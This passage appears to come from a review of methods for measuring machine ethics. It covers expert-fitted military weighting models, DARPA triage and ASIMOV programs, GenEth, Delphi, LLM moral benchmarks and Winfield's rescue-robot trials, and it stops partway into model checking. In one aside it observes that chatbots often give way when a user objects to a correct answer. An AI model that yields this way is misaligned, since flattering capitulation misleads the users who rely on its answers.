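Reed and colleagues count two people as agreeing on a scenario if both favor the same action, however strongly, or if both answer "neither". From the number of agreements (C) and disagreements (D) they calculate a statistic called gamma:

γ = (C − D) / (C + D)

Gamma (γ) runs from −1 for no agreement to 1 for complete agreement. Statisticians normally use it to compare rankings, but here it is only a rescaled percentage. The share of comparisons that ended in agreement is (1 + γ) / 2.

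To include the experts in the comparison, the team randomly split the 86 experts into two halves and scored one half, along with all the other raters, against the other half. They repeated this for 1,000 random splits and averaged the results.

| Source of the answers | γ | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted model | −0.065 | 46.8% |
| Metric of evil, refitted | −0.244 | 37.8% |
| Military experts | −0.246 | 37.7% |
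| All experts | −0.252 | 37.4% |
| Non-experts | −0.259 | 37.1% |
| Humanities experts | −0.260 | 37.0% |
| Random answers | −0.273 | 36.4% |
| Model with civilian non-maleficence only | −0.378 | 31.1% |
| Model with equal weights | −0.644 | 17.8% |

Experts agreed with one another about 37% of the time, barely more often than random answers agreed with them. The rate for non-experts was nearly as high. In these scenarios, the kind of expertise the survey recorded did little to increase agreement.

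The paper's significance tests treat 1,000 reshufflings of the same 86 people as 1,000 observations. With enough reshuffling, almost any gap becomes significant, even if no more experts are surveyed. By these tests, even the gap of 0.6 percentage points between humanities experts and random answers is too large to be chance.

Each action in a scenario violates one principle, so when all the weights are equal, as in the last row of the table, the two sides cancel out and the model always answers "neither". Its score of 17.8% is therefore the share of expert answers that were "neither". The random raters' score confirms this. Two of the five possible responses favor each action and one favors neither, so random answers should match 40% of the experts' choices of an action and 20% of their "neithers". That comes to 36.4% overall, exactly their score in the table.

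### Did the model outperform the experts?

Reed and colleagues' main finding is that their model agreed with the experts more than any other class of rater did, including the experts themselves. The figures are correct, but they are weak evidence of how well the model judges.

The team fitted and scored the model on the same six scenarios, so nobody knows how it would do on a new one. The team tried 625 combinations of weights, then about 100 small variations on the best one, and reported the score of whichever did best. The random splits don't provide an independent test, because every split drew on the same experts, whose answers had already guided the search.

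The comparison also favors any fixed set of answers close to the majority view. Suppose 60 out of 100 experts prefer action A and 40 prefer B. A program that always answers A, based only on which answer is more popular, agrees with 60% of them. Two experts chosen at random agree only about 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), because experts in the minority are mostly paired with people who disagree with them.

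Part of the model's lead arises simply because, with its fitted weights, it never outputs "neither", which made up only 18% of answers. A coin toss between the two actions would have matched half of the other 82%, or 41%, and so would also have outperformed the experts.

On average, 47% of the experts' answers matched the model's, 35% favored the opposite action and 18% were "neither". Choosing between the two actions by coin flip would match 41% on average, and the model's advantage over that is to be expected after so much fitting. A fairer test would freeze the weights, present new scenarios to new experts, and compare how often the model and a typical expert give the answer that most of the other experts give.

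### What the weights can show

If every violation counts as 1, only the order of the weights affects the model's answers. Weights of 1.00, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01 would produce the same six answers as the fitted ones. The 625 combinations in the search amount to 75 different rankings, including those with ties. So the survey can't show that experts give necessity about two-thirds as much weight as civilians. The 0.00 for prospect of success means only that it ranked last, and any number below 0.25 would have fit equally well. Reed and colleagues found the zero puzzling because their sources treat the principle as important.

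The equal-weights version scored poorly for a similar reason. It could only answer "neither", but a person who considers the principles equally important can still prefer one action because it does less damage. Reed and colleagues included this version to test the assumption, common in ethical codes, that all principles count equally.

They also conclude that harm to civilians does not completely overshadow the other principles. The weights don't support this, for the reason just given, but the experts' answers do. The civilians-only and equal-weights versions of the model differ only in the three scenarios where civilians are at stake. The gap between their scores implies that in those scenarios, the answers that spared civilians outnumbered the "neithers" by about 27 percentage points. Even if every "neither" in the survey came from those scenarios, at most 62% of the answers there favored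 sparing civilians. At least 38% of the time, experts were willing to accept harm to civilians or could not decide.

### The designers' own cautions

Reed and Jones openly acknowledge the metric of evil's limits, and much of what they say also applies to its successor. Both formulas only compare options, so the option they favour may still be something no commander should do. One participant in the later survey reported often being able to think of much better options than the two offered. Both formulas also reflect the values of the people whose answers the team used. The metric of evil gives no reasons for its result, so a commander who distrusts the result learns nothing from it, and one who trusts computers too much has no way to notice when a case is an exception.

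Reed and Jones worry more about the second kind of commander. In their experience with other decision software, users tend to treat a green or red display as certain. They warn that the metric could "justify completely immoral actions" if users misunderstand it or follow it blindly. Its designers declined to call it suitable for practical use.

Reed and colleagues also warn that someone could deliberately adjust the weights to justify a questionable action. They doubt that fixed weights are right in principle, since self-defense may matter more than justice in one situation and less in another. Separate weights for each type of situation might help, but someone would first have to define the types and then run a survey for each.

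### In the Moment: matching one person

When experts disagree this much, a formula fitted to the whole panel must contradict many of its members. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US military, has tried matching algorithms to individuals instead. DARPA (2022) announced a program called In the Moment for situations in which two experienced leaders might make different decisions and neither would be clearly wrong. Its researchers want to know whether people are more willing to hand decisions to a machine that decides as they would. Some teams measure people's decision-making, Kitware and Parallax Advanced Research build the algorithms, and CACI runs the evaluation (DARPA, 2023).

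The first phase dealt with medical triage, in which a medic with too many casualties must decide whom to treat first. A medic answers short triage problems, and researchers use the answers to estimate attributes such as how strongly the medic favors saving the greatest number of lives. Developers then set up algorithms that resemble the medic to different degrees. The medic sees the decisions of several unnamed decision-makers and rates how much to trust each one.

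The algorithms are mostly language models instructed to favor an attribute, such as fairness or risk aversion. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) provides scenarios for testing them, with each answer labeled as high or low on one of these attributes. A model passes if it picks the answer that fits its instructions. In an example from *ALIGN* (2025), a thief and a person who tried to stop the thief both need treatment. When instructed to favor high "moral desert", the idea that people should get what they deserve, the model first treats the person who tried to stop the thief.

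In these tests, the instructions determine the right answer. If the same model were told to ignore what people deserve, it would pass by ignoring it. This makes the tests easy to score, but a pass shows only that developers can steer the model.

Early evidence that steering affects trust was weak. *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* (Cohn, Bixler and colleagues, 2025) describes three studies from one of the program's teams. The first, with ten participants, found that people's triage decisions fall into recognizable clusters. The second tested whether 32 medics, physicians, nurses and paramedics put more trust in an algorithm that was similar to them on two attributes, concern for the number of lives saved and concern for the survivors' quality of life. Similarity did not significantly predict trust for either attribute. The team had asked only about 12 questions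 per attribute, though its own analysis suggested that an accurate profile takes 30 to 50.

For the third study, the team added injury-severity scores to the scenarios and showed participants the options that the algorithm had rejected. This time similarity predicted trust and willingness to delegate for the number of lives saved, but not for quality of life. The team then developed a new way of calculating people's profiles, applied it to the same data, and found the relationship for both attributes. The new method may well be better, since it uses a larger group's answers to interpret each person's choices. But the team devised it after seeing the weak result, so it needs to be tested on new data, as do the weights of Reed and colleagues.

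The evaluation team has stronger results. McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, report on 64 military medical personnel, most of them probably combat medics, since medics made up 52 of the 75 people recruited. The study used four attributes:

- Merit focus: giving priority to patients who are less to blame for the situation.
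- Affiliation focus: giving priority to patients from one's own unit.
- Personal safety: putting one's own safety first when there is danger.
- Search or stay: looking for more casualties instead of treating those already found.

Similarity again predicted trust, but the correlation was only about 0.22, so similarity accounted for roughly 5% of the variation in trust ratings. When participants had to choose between an algorithm matched to them and an unmatched one, they chose the matched one 85% of the time. These findings are compatible because a person who trusts one decision-maker slightly more than another will still choose it when there are only two options. The weak correlation is the less encouraging result for a military that wants to know how much medics would rely on such a system.

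The UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) ran trials with the same methods in October 2025. Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, published in March 2026, describes the trials but gives no results. Participants learned only afterwards that they were dealing with AI. Concealing this means that any difference in trust must come from the decisions themselves, but it also leaves unknown how medics would respond if they knew that a machine was choosing whom to treat.

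A deeper problem with using one person as the ground truth is that an algorithm scores well for sharing that person's biases. A medic who puts comrades first will find an algorithm that does the same sensible. Under the First Geneva Convention, only urgent medical reasons may decide the order in which the wounded are treated. This rule may not settle the order when two patients have comparable injuries, but an algorithm that also favoured comrades when injuries were unequal would break it, and the medic would rate it highly for doing so. Reed and colleagues' panel at least reduces the influence of any one member's prejudices.

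According to Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026), the program has moved on to cybersecurity, and DARPA wants people to delegate 85% of decisions to AI, up from 60% in the first phase. That goal is reasonable only if the delegated decisions are good. This may be easier to check in cybersecurity than in triage, because people can often find out later whether a defense worked.

### ASIMOV: measuring ethical difficulty

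DARPA's other program in this area is ASIMOV, short for Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values. According to DARPA's *ASIMOV* page, the program aims to measure how ethically difficult a military situation is and how ready an autonomous system is to act in it. It does not build weapons. The program manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible." DARPA (2024) named seven contractors, among them Lockheed Martin, Kitware and the University of New South Wales.

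Part of the problem is how to weigh one ethical consideration against another, which Reed and colleagues also faced. In *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025) of the University of New South Wales propose calculating the weights from simulations instead of a survey. They start from how much an attribute, such as risk to the troops, varies between simulated situations under each course of action. They argue that an attribute should get less weight if it varies by a similar amount whatever the commander does.

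Their first formula does the opposite, because it sets each weight in proportion to entropy, which is highest when the variation is spread evenly over the courses of action. Suppose there are two courses of action, and risk to the troops varies equally under both, while 95% of the variation in civilian harm occurs under one of them. The formula then gives risk to the troops about 78% of the weight and civilian harm about 22%.

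Even with the formula corrected, how much an attribute varies would not show how much it matters morally. Akay and colleagues acknowledge this. They assume that the commander has already built moral importance into the scales the simulation uses for each attribute, and they leave the final choice of action to the commander. But to build importance into the scales, the commander must decide how much each attribute matters, which is what the weights were supposed to determine.

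Kitware and its partners have gone furthest toward a working benchmark with *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026). It starts from the principles that military AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable, and breaks these down into 135 things that a simulator can measure, such as whether a drone detects a particular vehicle. In the demonstration, a drone searches an area for targets such as a mobile radar and reports what it finds. The designers set a pass mark for each measurement, such as detecting a vehicle in at least half of the camera frames in which it is visible, and no panel of experts judges the drone's behavior.

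Each measurement also has an ethical difficulty from 0 to 100. For detecting vehicles, the difficulty depends on rain, fog, altitude and the time of day. These factors make a vehicle harder to see, which matters ethically if the drone might mistake a bus for a radar truck, but they do not make it harder to know what to do. A commander who sees a correctly identified radar next to a school on a clear day faces a much harder ethical decision than one looking at an empty field through fog. The benchmark can also vary the number of bystanders, which is closer to what most people would mean by ethical difficulty.

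A drone can score higher by failing an easy test, because its score for a run is the lowest difficulty among the tests it passed. A separate confidence figure gives the share of tests it passed. In the worked example, a drone passes tests with difficulties of 30, 50 and 80, and scores 30 with 100% confidence. On the next run it fails the easiest test and scores 50 with 67% confidence. Diller and colleagues report the two numbers together because a buyer who compared drones by score alone could prefer one that had failed a test.

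## Language models compared with the public and with ethicists

Reed and colleagues wrote scenarios in which two principles conflict, and their military experts rarely agreed about them. By contrast, Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, believe that machines should not make decisions on which ethicists genuinely disagree. In *GenEth* (2014), they built a program that learns from cases on which ethicists agree, then compared its answers with those of a panel.

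### The ethical Turing test

GenEth learns from pairs of actions. An ethicist describes a case with two options, states which is better, and rates how far each option satisfies or violates the relevant duties. In one type of case, a car must either take control from its driver or leave the driver alone. Suppose the driver keeps drifting out of the lane, with nothing ahead. Taking control scores 1 for staying in lane and −1 for respecting the driver's autonomy, and leaving the driver alone scores the reverse. The program subtracts the scores for leaving the driver alone from the scores for taking control, which gives 2 for staying in lane and −2 for autonomy.

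The program uses inductive logic programming. It starts with a principle so general that it ranks every action above every other, then sets minimum values for these differences until the principle fits all the ethicist's verdicts. Where one set of minimums is not enough, it adds an alternative clause. After six driving cases, the principle has five clauses, and an action is preferable if it meets any of them. One clause requires only that the action do better at keeping the car in its lane, and another only that it do better at preventing imminent harm to people.

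In 1950 Alan Turing proposed judging a machine's intelligence by whether people could tell its written answers from a person's. What Anderson and Anderson call an ethical Turing test instead measures how often a program's answers match those of ethicists. Five ethicists answered 28 multiple-choice questions on four subjects: reminding patients to take medication, trying again to persuade a patient who has refused treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. The first two subjects come from the Andersons' earlier medical-ethics programs.

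The ethicists gave the same answer as the program 123 times out of 140, or 88%. One matched it on all 28 questions, and the others on 25, 25, 24 and 21. They disagreed most about refused treatment, but on every question the majority gave the same answer as the program.

The ethicist who always agreed with the program was working on the project. Without that person, the agreement rate falls to 95 out of 112, or 85%. The program had also learned from 17 of the 28 questions, so on those it was bound to repeat the answers it had been given. The outside ethicists' agreement on those 17 shows only that they share the training verdicts. The other 11 questions tested whether the program could extend those verdicts to new cases.

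Anderson and Anderson expect a better result if they reword the questions to make the ethical features clearer. This might clear up misunderstandings, but the ethicists would also learn which features the program uses, which would make them more likely to agree with it.

The driving principle also has a gap that the test did not reveal. Suppose a driver swerves out of the lane to avoid a child, and the car could take control and steer back. Taking control meets the first of the clauses above because it does better at lane-keeping and that clause has no condition about harm, while leaving the driver alone meets the other because it does better at preventing harm. The principle therefore ranks each action above the other, and gives protecting the child no priority over staying in the lane. None of the six training cases involved leaving the lane to save someone, and Anderson and Anderson acknowledge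 that so few cases cannot cover everything an assisted car would face. Adding one more case would probably close this gap, but someone would have to anticipate the situation.

### Delphi and the judgment of the crowd

A program like GenEth covers only a few types of dilemma. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) wanted a system that could judge almost any everyday action, and they based its answers on the public's judgments. Their system, Delphi, takes a short description and returns a short verdict. It classes "helping a friend" as good and "helping a friend spread fake news" as bad. It classes killing a bear as wrong, killing one to save a child as okay, and killing one to please a child as wrong.

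To build Delphi, the team started from Unicorn, a language model that specializes in common-sense questions, and trained it further on 1.7 million moral judgments from crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks online. This collection, the Commonsense Norm Bank, combines five earlier ones, and many of its situations come from the website Reddit, including a forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a quarrel. Each example pairs a situation (s) with a judgment (j). Training adjusts the model so that the recorded judgments become as probable as possible, which probably means maximizing a sum like this one:

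Σ log p(jₙ | sₙ)

Delphi's judgments matched the crowd's on 92.8% of the Norm Bank examples it had not seen in training. GPT-3, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI, matched them on 60.2%. GPT-3 had not been through the same training, so some of the gap may reflect Delphi's exposure to how these workers phrase and grade things. The result does show that a model can learn to predict the crowd's judgments on new situations, which was far from obvious in 2021.

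Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, objected to what Delphi does with those predictions. Descriptive ethics studies what people think is right, and normative ethics studies what actually is. Jiang and colleagues called Delphi a descriptive model, but a description of opinion would show that people disagree. Delphi gives one verdict, often on a situation that nobody has judged, so someone who types in a plan and reads "it's wrong" is being told not to carry it out.

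Talat and colleagues point out that the developers also graded some of Delphi's answers themselves. The developers marked Delphi's answer that you shouldn't drink coffee if you're pregnant as approximately correct, although the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists recommends moderate consumption. This example also shows that much of the data isn't about morality. Delphi called it "bad" for someone with a soy allergy to drink soy milk, which is unwise rather than unethical.

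Talat and colleagues object mainly to averaging people's moral judgments. In 1907 the statistician Francis Galton reported that the average of fairgoers' guesses at the weight of an ox was very close to the truth. Averaging worked because the ox had a weight, and people's errors in both directions cancelled out. Talat and colleagues consider it a category error to treat morality the same way. In parts of Europe most people hold prejudiced views of Roma, and a model trained on their judgments could learn the prejudice as a norm. People also improve their moral views through argument, which is impossible with an average. The crowd workers never agreed to Delphi's new verdicts, so it is unclear who should be held responsible for those verdicts.

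The crowd workers also lacked diversity. Those described in the source collections were overwhelmingly white and lived in the United States. Jiang and colleagues had acknowledged that the judgments mainly reflect English-speaking American culture.

In a revised version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues defend learning from examples by appealing to the philosopher John Rawls. In 1951 Rawls proposed building ethical principles from the considered judgments of many people. He later added constraints of justice that can overrule popular views, and described ethics as working "from both ends". Jiang and colleagues present Delphi as the bottom-up half of such a system and leave the top-down constraints to future work. They also argue that AI could not yet follow abstract principles in complicated situations, and that people already use AI to screen job applications and drive cars, whether or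 not anyone teaches it morality. In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025), Jiang, Hwang and colleagues add that millions of people already use chatbots to help them make decisions.

In GeekWire's *Teaching artificial intelligence right from wrong*, Yejin Choi, who led the work on Delphi, compares training it to teaching a child. Teaching a child right from wrong does not make the child a moral authority, and Delphi's website warned against using its output as advice.

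The appeal to Rawls answers part of the criticism by giving a reason to collect ordinary judgments. But Rawls saw those judgments as material to be corrected, and Delphi had no way to correct the crowd when it is unjust. Part of the objection about description depends on how Delphi's answers are worded. If Delphi reported that 80% of American crowd workers would call an action rude, it would be doing descriptive ethics, and readers could decide what to make of it. Averaging is less of a worry in the many everyday cases where nearly everyone agrees for good reasons.

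### Tests of newer models

Newer language models answer moral questions without special training on a collection like the Norm Bank. Some researchers score the models' verdicts, others score their reasoning, and others measure how good the answers seem to readers.

*Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) mainly examines the verdicts that eight models, including GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, gave on classic dilemmas. In the trolley problem, a lever can divert a runaway trolley from five people to one. Seven models would pull the lever and one declined to choose. In the footbridge version, the only way to save the five is to push a person into the trolley's path. Six models would not push the person, Gemini would, and one declined to choose.

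Most people would also pull the lever but not push. The paper concludes that the models reproduced the moral significance people attach to personal force and intention. This conclusion goes further than the evidence, because philosophers and psychologists have discussed these two cases for decades, and the models' training data almost certainly includes much of that discussion. A model can give the same answers as most people by repeating what it learned from that discussion. The models' answers varied more on a lifeboat dilemma.

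*Benchmarking Machine Ethics*, a 2026 workshop paper by Dennis, Slavkovik and Quan, reviews several tests that show larger differences between models and people. The Greatest Good Benchmark uses a psychological questionnaire about utilitarian attitudes. Many models strongly endorsed helping everyone impartially but rejected harming some people to help others, a combination that doesn't fully match the public's answers or any standard philosophical position. In another test, Morables, models choose the moral of each of 709 fables from several options. Even strong models sometimes contradicted their own earlier answers when the question was framed differently.

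A post on the BMJ blogs describes an honesty test with set answers. The author keeps the scenarios secret so that nobody can prepare for them, which also makes it less likely that a model has seen the answers in training. ChatGPT's only error was failing to recognize that a requirement was mandatory. It gave the right answer after the author pointed this out, but that is weak evidence of understanding, since chatbots often give way when a user objects. The author could have checked whether ChatGPT was just giving way by objecting to a correct answer as well.

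*Are LLMs complicated ethical dilemma analyzers?* (2025) compares the reasoning of language models with expert opinions on 196 dilemmas. The study first uses a prompt to condense each expert opinion into five short sections on the problem, the key factors, relevant history and theory, ways to resolve the problem, and the main lessons. In one example, about who deserves credit for scientific research, the key factors include originality, effort and the difference between intellectual and technical contributions. The proposed resolution is a review by independent scientists or an ethics committee.

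This format can show that a model found the right considerations but proposed a poor solution, which comparing verdicts would miss. But condensing an opinion involves some of the same choices as encoding a case for SIROCCO. If an expert's advice depended on a qualification, the short version might drop it, and a model that included it would then seem to match the expert less closely.

In a 2024 experiment by Aharoni and colleagues, described in Neuroscience News' *AI Outperforms Humans in Moral Judgments*, participants rated answers to ethical questions without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. They overwhelmingly rated the AI's answers as more virtuous, intelligent and trustworthy. A 2025 study by Dillion, Mondal and colleagues found that a language model rivalled an expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise.

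Hiding the source is a strength because it prevents readers from marking an answer down for coming from a machine. But the ratings measure how convincing an answer is, and fluent, well-organized writing is convincing whether or not the advice is good. Readers who need the advice are less likely to be able to tell the difference.

### Can a benchmark measure ethics?

In *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics* (2025), LaCroix and Luccioni argue that no test could measure whether an AI system is ethical. A benchmark combines a set of test cases with a metric for comparing systems, and the metric requires correct answers. Many ethical benchmarks take their cases from moral dilemmas, but philosophers designed these dilemmas to expose conflicts between theories, not to have correct answers. A utilitarian would both pull the lever and push the person off the footbridge, since one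 death is better than five. A follower of Immanuel Kant would refuse to push, because pushing uses a person merely as a means. A tester would have to choose a theory before marking either answer wrong.

LaCroix and Luccioni also argue that a benchmark for ethics assumes moral realism, the view that there are objective moral facts. AI researchers seldom defend this disputed view before publishing scores. LaCroix and Luccioni prefer to talk about values rather than ethics, because values belong to somebody and a tester who uses the word has to specify whose they are.

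This is a good objection to a leaderboard that ranks models by how ethical they are, but a weaker one to the tests themselves, since most of their results would still hold if described more modestly. Anderson and Anderson measured agreement with five ethicists, and that figure means the same whether or not moral facts exist. People also usually judge one another without settling such questions first. For example, a nursing home can dismiss a carer who steals from residents without taking a position on moral realism.

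One reply is to restrict tests to narrow subjects. Anderson and Anderson expect more agreement about how machines should treat people than about how people should treat one another. The annotation for *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) suggests that the form of the question matters too. Three people read 100 everyday dilemmas and chose the better action. In one round of these choices, any two of them agreed 65% to 68% of the time, where guessing would produce about 50%. A statistic called kappa (κ) corrects for chance. It is 0 when people agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree:

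κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For two people who agree 65% of the time, kappa is (0.65 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.30. For all three, kappa was 0.32, but it was 0.92 when they judged what would benefit the person described in the dilemma. People who disagree about what is right overall may still agree almost completely about what is good for one person.

The researchers settled disagreements by majority vote. With two options and these rates of agreement, all three people must have agreed on only about half of the dilemmas. On the other half, the official answer would have been reversed if one person in the majority had changed their mind. So a model that matched every official answer would have matched some that were close to accidental.

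Another reply is to score something other than the verdict. In *Beyond Verdicts*, presented at the AAAI artificial intelligence conference in 2026, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers that evaluate language models' moral competence. All but one tested verdicts, and 75% compared them with a ground truth. Only 39% assessed the quality of the models' reasoning.

Snoswell and colleagues agree with LaCroix and Luccioni that ground truth is usually out of reach in ethics, but they don't conclude that testing is hopeless. We don't require other people to share all our moral views, only to be reasonable. They propose holding models to the same standard, with four parts:

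- The model's verdicts stay within the range that reasonable people could accept.
- It can justify them with adequate reasons.
- It treats morally similar cases alike.
- When it makes mistakes, they are reasonable ones.

Consistency is the easiest of these to test, because a tester can change a morally irrelevant detail and see whether the verdict changes. Testing whether a verdict is within the acceptable range is harder, because somebody has to decide where the range ends, and that decision is a looser kind of ground truth. People may still agree that an answer is outrageous even if they can't agree on the best one. The survey counts ten papers that assess whether verdicts are reasonable, but later describes this part of the standard as untouched.

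A model can also produce a good justification that had no influence on its verdict. None of the 69 papers checked for this. Researchers could do so by removing the fact cited in the justification and seeing whether the verdict changes. If a model's justification for calling a lie wrong is that the victim lost money, but it gives the same verdict when no money was lost, the stated reason was not the whole reason.

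Snoswell and colleagues also want tests of moral sensitivity, the ability to notice that a situation raises an ethical question. Nearly every test in their survey gives the model a short story in which almost every detail matters, which they compare to doing 99% of the work for it. An assistant that manages someone's email has to notice the one troubling message among thousands. By their count, only one paper gave models anything like this unfiltered information, using text-based adventure games, and only three tested whether a model can tell that it needs more information before judging.

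### Why shared test cases are hard to build

Other branches of AI advanced quickly once researchers tested their systems on the same problems. Dennis and colleagues want a shared set of problems for machine ethics too. Researchers have published several collections, but Dennis and colleagues know of none from machine ethics that anyone uses outside the team that made it. They give four reasons why a shared set is difficult to achieve.

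1. Researchers rarely specify which ability they are testing. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to turn a photo of an ex-partner into pornography. The chatbot makes a judgment if it classifies the request as wrong, and a decision if it refuses. A model could pass a test of the first and still produce the image. Most tests of language models cover only judgment.
2. The right answer may depend on who will act. In one well-known example, Hal, who is diabetic, has lost his insulin and could save his life by breaking into Carla's house to take hers. A program that advises Hal leaves the decision to him. A robot that could break in itself faces a different question, even if all the other facts are the same.
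3. Systems differ in what they take into account. Some consider only safety, while others include privacy or psychological well-being, and GenEth has even treated a robot's readiness for its tasks as an ethical matter. A shared case would have to work for programs that reason about duties, consequences or intentions, and for robots that receive sensor readings instead of a story.
4. Many cases have no single correct answer, especially across cultures. Dennis and colleagues suggest that a benchmark should allow a range of acceptable answers and perhaps score the explanation.

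Companies keep updating their language models, so two researchers who test a model with the same name a month apart can get different behavior. Dennis and colleagues recommend recording the version, date and settings, saving the outputs, and repeating the test to measure how much the model has changed.

The fourth reason matters less if researchers stop relying on dilemmas. Dennis and colleagues themselves suggest that many people considering such machines for everyday life care less about whether a machine can resolve dilemmas than about whether it has basic moral competence. They want to know whether a health care system will put patients ahead of its designers' deals with drug companies, or whether a household robot will interrupt its cleaning to stop a child falling down the stairs. Few people would dispute the right answers in these cases. A realistic test is hard to build, though, because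 a robot may give the right answer when asked about a falling child and still fail to detect one.

### The public, experts or the law as ground truth

Scoring a model against the public measures how well it predicts popular opinion. This is useful to a company that wants to know whether customers will find its chatbot's behavior acceptable. But Snoswell and colleagues point out that majority votes can contradict one another even when every voter is consistent. Suppose three people judge whether a salesman lied, and all agree that he lied if and only if his statement was false and he believed it was false.

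| | Was it false? | Did he believe it was false? | Did he lie? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second person | Yes | No | No |
| Third person | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Separate majorities found that the salesman said something false, that he believed it was false, and that he didn't lie. A model trained to match all three answers would learn a contradiction that nobody in the group believes. Reporting how the votes split would at least reveal the problem.

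When a model is tested against experts, a good score means that it answers as a profession or a panel would. Experts can often explain their verdicts, so a tester can compare reasons as well. But a whole profession can be wrong. In the Tuskegee study, from 1932 to 1972, US government doctors left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated to observe the disease. The Hastings Center's *What If AI Could Be a Bioethics Scholar* asks whether an AI overseeing that study would have questioned it. An AI that did so would have lost marks if its testers had used the judgments of the doctors running the study as ground truth.

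When the law is the ground truth, testers can look up the rule. Zhong and colleagues list programs based on the laws of war, the rules of the air and Britain's Highway Code. Scores against such rules measure compliance. Testers have to specify the country and the date, because laws differ between countries and change over time. A program can also comply without representing the purpose of a rule. The laws of war protect cultural heritage, and a targeting program can obey them by checking a list of protected sites. It would pass a test that used the same list, but it could fail to protect an ancient library missing from that list.

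## Robot trials and model checking of the same design

Besides comparing verdicts, researchers can test a machine that acts by putting it in a dangerous situation and counting how often someone comes to harm, or by searching its program for any situation in which it would choose badly. Researchers in Bristol and Liverpool did both with one design, a robot that keeps people from walking into a hole.

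### The robot and the hole

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, gave their robot a simulator of itself and its surroundings, which they call a consequence engine. For each move the robot could make, the engine simulates what would happen to the robot and to any person nearby. It then scores the danger to each of them, with 0 for safe, 4 for a low-speed collision and 10 for a fall into a hole. In their example, a robot and a person are both heading for the hole.

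| Robot's move | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | Person falls |
| Ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | Robot collides with person |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Person falls |

If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot makes a move that is safe for itself. Otherwise it makes the move that is least dangerous for the person. Here it should move ahead and to the right and bump into the person, because a collision is less dangerous for the person than a fall. Winfield and colleagues point out that this rule resembles Isaac Asimov's fictional first law of robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human or, through inaction, to allow a human to come to harm. They call the robot minimally ethical and don't claim that an ethicist would accept it as ethical.

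The trials used e-pucks, small wheeled robots. Robot A had the consequence engine, and robot H played the person. H drove straight ahead and turned away from anything its infrared sensors picked up nearby. It could not detect the hole, a 60-centimeter square that existed only in software. A could therefore save H by driving into its path and making it turn.

A's engine ran on a laptop and started over every half second. The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so in half a second it could simulate about 300 seconds, enough for 10 seconds of each of 30 possible moves. Each move was to a point on a grid around the hole and A's destination.

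To score so many moves, Winfield and colleagues replaced the rule with a sum. One part of the sum favored moves toward A's destination. A second, stronger part favored moves toward H, but only when the engine predicted that H was in danger. With suitable weights, a sum like this produces the same choices as the rule.

### Three sets of trials

| Trial | Robots | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A alone | Not reported | A always avoided the hole |
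| 2 | A and H | Not reported | A always saved H |
| 3 | A, H and H2 | 33 | A saved one in 16 runs, both in 3 and neither in 14 |

The third trial added a second "person", H2, and started both at the same distance from the hole. A saved at least one of them in 58% of runs and neither in 42%, according to a blog post by Winfield (2014).

In the failed runs, A had time to save one of the two robots. Videos showed it starting toward one, turning toward the other when the engine detected that the second robot was also in danger, and reaching neither in time. Winfield calls this dithering. The engine kept no record of its last choice, so nothing favored finishing one rescue over starting another. In the successful runs, small differences in position or timing had led the engine to detect one robot's danger first.

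Winfield and colleagues left out a rule for choosing between H and H2 because they thought such a rule should rest on ethical rather than engineering grounds. That makes sense for a choice between, say, a child and an adult, but H and H2 were interchangeable, so almost any way of picking one would have been better than saving neither.

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2015), in *Ethics for Autonomous Robots*, argue that sticking to the first decision would be just as bad, but in this trial it would probably have saved someone in most of the failed runs. Sticking to the first decision would do worse when the situation changes, for example if the first person stops walking and the second doesn't. A compromise would be to switch only when the other person's danger is clearly greater. A reader of Winfield's post pointed out that Asimov had already thought of the problem. In *The Robots of Dawn*, a robot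 facing two equal harms picks one at random and sticks to its choice.

The engine's short memory also had an advantage. The engine assumed that H would keep going in a straight line, which was never quite true, but starting afresh every half second let it correct the error as A got closer. This made A's predictions good enough to save H in the second trial, but it also made A dither in the third.

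The trials were easy in two respects. External cameras tracked the robots and software gave A the hole's location, so A never had to find either with its own sensors. H also always turned away when A got close, whereas a person might step around a small robot and continue toward the hole.

### How model checking works

Trials show only what happened in the runs carried out, while model checking covers every run of a model. The model consists of states, each a full description of the model at one moment, and transitions, which are steps from one state to another. A run is a path through the states.

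In an example adapted from Louise Dennis's 2021 talk *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, a robot has two rules. The first is to stop if it believes there is an obstacle, and the second is to follow a path if it believes there is one. The robot uses the first rule that applies and waits if neither does.

```
            obstacle, no path
         +------------------------>  STOP
         |  obstacle, path
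         +------------------------>  STOP
LOOK ----+
         |  no obstacle, path
         +------------------------>  FOLLOW PATH
         |  no obstacle, no path
         +------------------------>  WAIT

After each action, the robot returns to LOOK.
```

An engineer then states a property that should hold in every run, such as "whenever the robot believes there is an obstacle, it stops". In symbols:

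□(B(obstacle) → stop)

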